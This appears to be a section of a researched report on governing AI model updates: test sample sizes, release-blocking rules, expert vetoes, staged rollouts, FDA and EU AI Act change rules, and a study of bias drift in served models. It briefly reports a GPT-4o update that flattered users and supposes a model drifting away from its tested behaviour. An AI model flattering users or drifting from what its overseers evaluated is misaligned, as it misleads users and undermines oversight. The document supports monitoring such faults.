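A human panel could hardly test each update against every earlier version. Showing that an equally good update is no more than five points worse than one earlier version takes about 620 decisive comparisons. Testing it against twelve would take over 7,400, or nearly $15,000 at a hypothetical price of $2 each. A cheaper compromise, which Feng and colleagues did not test, would be to compare each update only with its predecessor, the starting version and the best version so far. They do suggest that experts could carry out a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

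### Behaviours that can block an update

A release rule must also list the behaviours that can stop an update even if its average score is good. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes such a rule for firms that build on another company's model. The firm writes down what its application requires, groups its tests by what could go wrong, and holds the update for review if any group misses its threshold. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, over 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must follow the required format, and no code may break the security rules.

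The researchers tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login code stayed stable across the models, but structured output varied, which an overall score could have hidden. But the researchers chose their thresholds by intuition, and some answers passed on one run and failed on another.

A limit of zero violations also means little without a sample size. A model that breaks a security rule in 1% of its answers has a 78% chance of producing 25 answers without a violation. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 answers with no violations.

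Thresholds like these suit behaviour that a program can check. People will always find some answers condescending or flattering, so a limit of zero would block every update. A company can instead check whether evaluators report the behaviour more often in the new version than in the frozen reference when they judge both in the same round.

### How much weight to give a few uneasy experts

OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update after favourable user tests, although some expert testers felt uneasy. It later said that such concerns could block a launch. This policy makes sense for other updates too, because in an average rating, small benefits to many people can outweigh serious harm to a few. If an update slightly pleases 999 users and encourages a delusion in the thousandth, its average rating will probably rise. An expert who comes across the harmful conversation can object however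 popular the update is.

The arguments against letting testers veto an update are also serious. Engineers cannot work out what to repair from "It feels off", and a tester who has used the old version every day may dislike any change. Delaying an update keeps improvements, including safety fixes, from users. And if a single objection can block a release, more testers will mean more false alarms.

Suppose each of five testers independently objects to 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones.

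| Objections needed to hold an update | Faulty updates held | Sound updates held |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 41% |
| Two | 91% | 8% |

Requiring two objections to block an update prevents most of the false alarms and still catches nearly all the faulty updates. But the calculation fails if testers influence each other, so each should write a report before they discuss the update. The rule may also need an exception for faults that only one specialist can recognise.

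A company can also let testers pause a release without letting them cancel it. During the pause, the testers supply the conversations that worried them, and someone turns their concern into a question that a fresh panel can answer without knowing which version wrote each reply. If the concern is flattery, the panel might compare replies to users who are plainly wrong. With 196 decisive comparisons, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a version that it judges more flattering 60% of the time. If the panel finds nothing, the company can release the update on a fixed date and record the objection.

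Those records would eventually show how far to trust the testers. Suppose their alarms are no more reliable than the complaints in the earlier invented example, where 4 of 23 surges followed a faulty update. Pausing for every alarm would still be worthwhile if releasing a faulty update did more than 4.75 times as much harm as a needless pause. A two-day pause easily meets that condition when the fault could harm many people, but an indefinite veto might not.

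### Staged rollout and rollback

Releasing an update to a small share of users first limits the harm a missed fault can do, but it also limits the evidence of that fault. Suppose a product has ten million conversations a day, a fault spoils one in 1,000, and 2% of the affected users complain. If 1% of conversations use the new version for two days, the fault spoils 200 conversations instead of the 20,000 in a full release, but it produces only four complaints.

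If users also make one unrelated complaint per 1,000 conversations, those four complaints arrive among about 200 others. The number of unrelated complaints varies by about 14 by chance, so a chart of complaint counts would not reveal the extra four. A person who reads all 204 might notice that four describe the same odd behaviour, so having somebody read the reports helps a good deal in a staged rollout.

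Each stage also has to last long enough for slow faults to appear. A two-day stage would probably reveal an error that occurs when users resume a session after an hour, but not an attachment that grows over a month.

The company should decide before release what would trigger a rollback, and should keep a suitable older version ready to run. The immediate predecessor may share the fault, as reportedly happened when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. A safer choice is the last version that passed a comparison with the fixed reference. The company must also check the conversations it has collected since the faulty version went live, because training the next version on them may bring the fault back.

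### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

In December 2022, Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan, and changes that follow the approved plan need no new application. The Federal Register (2024) announced final guidance on such plans for AI software in December of that year, and the current edition dates from August 2025.

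In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks manufacturers to describe their planned changes, how they will develop and test them, and what effects they expect. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), each change must be specific, limited and verifiable. The manufacturer must state its acceptance criteria in advance, keep the test data separate, and check that performance has not declined in areas the update was not meant to change. The plan also covers monitoring in real use and the conditions for a rollback.

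A plan can cover retraining a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but not adding a new kind of prediction. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be selling the device illegally.

Two of the rules are directly relevant to accumulated loss. First, the manufacturer has to assess the planned changes in combination as well as one at a time. The second rule concerns later devices. Manufacturers can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. Under the statute, only the version that the FDA reviewed before any changes under the plan may serve as the predicate. This keeps the reference fixed, so a chain of updates can't lower the standard for later devices without further FDA review. According to Brown and Szewczyk, an updated version can become a predicate once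 the FDA has cleared it separately.

This approach would be harder to apply to a general chatbot. A device that looks for strokes has one purpose and doctors can check its answers, whereas retraining a chatbot may change its behaviour on subjects that nobody listed. A company could still use part of the approach by stating before each update what should change, what should stay the same and how it will check both.

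The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a similar provision for systems whose uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the law. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, modifications that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

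Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them throughout their lifetime. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

For models that learn continuously, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting total drift. A model could keep changing within a set distance of the version that evaluators tested, and crossing the limit would trigger a new evaluation. The Initiative gives an example of why limiting each step would not be enough. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from their satisfaction may refuse a little less often each week until it no longer behaves as it did in the test. The Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what the model has learned, and admits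 that none of these measures is fully developed.

### When an audit of a served model expires

A firm that uses another company's model may not control when it is updated. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and employers can rely on the result for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether such a result would still describe the model after a year.

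The study asked language models to decide whether to invest in a startup and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied between pitches. No human evaluators took part, because each answer was just a decision and an amount. Four models answered in September 2025. A year later, only a dated version of GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way, so Facchini gave it the same prompts again.

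The overall pattern of bias changed significantly. The preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a preference for French names disappeared. But none of the nine effects changed significantly by itself once the analysis allowed for the small number of names and for multiple tests. There is also no record of which model produced the 2025 responses, so the study can't show why the results differed.

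Replacement models kept the preference for elite universities but sometimes expressed it differently. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more than the others. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more, but the gap in the chance of getting any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A release rule based only on the size of investments would have approved a model with a larger bias. Human evaluation could miss a fault in the same way if a company tracks only one symptom, such as open praise, and the model starts flattering users in other ways.

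Providers gave customers little help in planning for these changes. They stated notice periods of zero to six months before retiring a model. In the two cases Facchini could check, Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months' notice instead of six. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. As Facchini reads it, the EU AI Act sets no notice period either, so a firm may have to monitor a high-risk system while another company decides when the model inside it changes.

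Facchini recommends that every response identify the version that produced it, and that audits take place when the model changes instead of on a fixed date. This would work for announced replacements, but GPT-4.1's answers changed without an announcement that an auditor could have acted on. A firm therefore also needs to rerun a small set of prompts every week or so. If the answers shift, it can ask its evaluators to judge the model again before the next audit is due.
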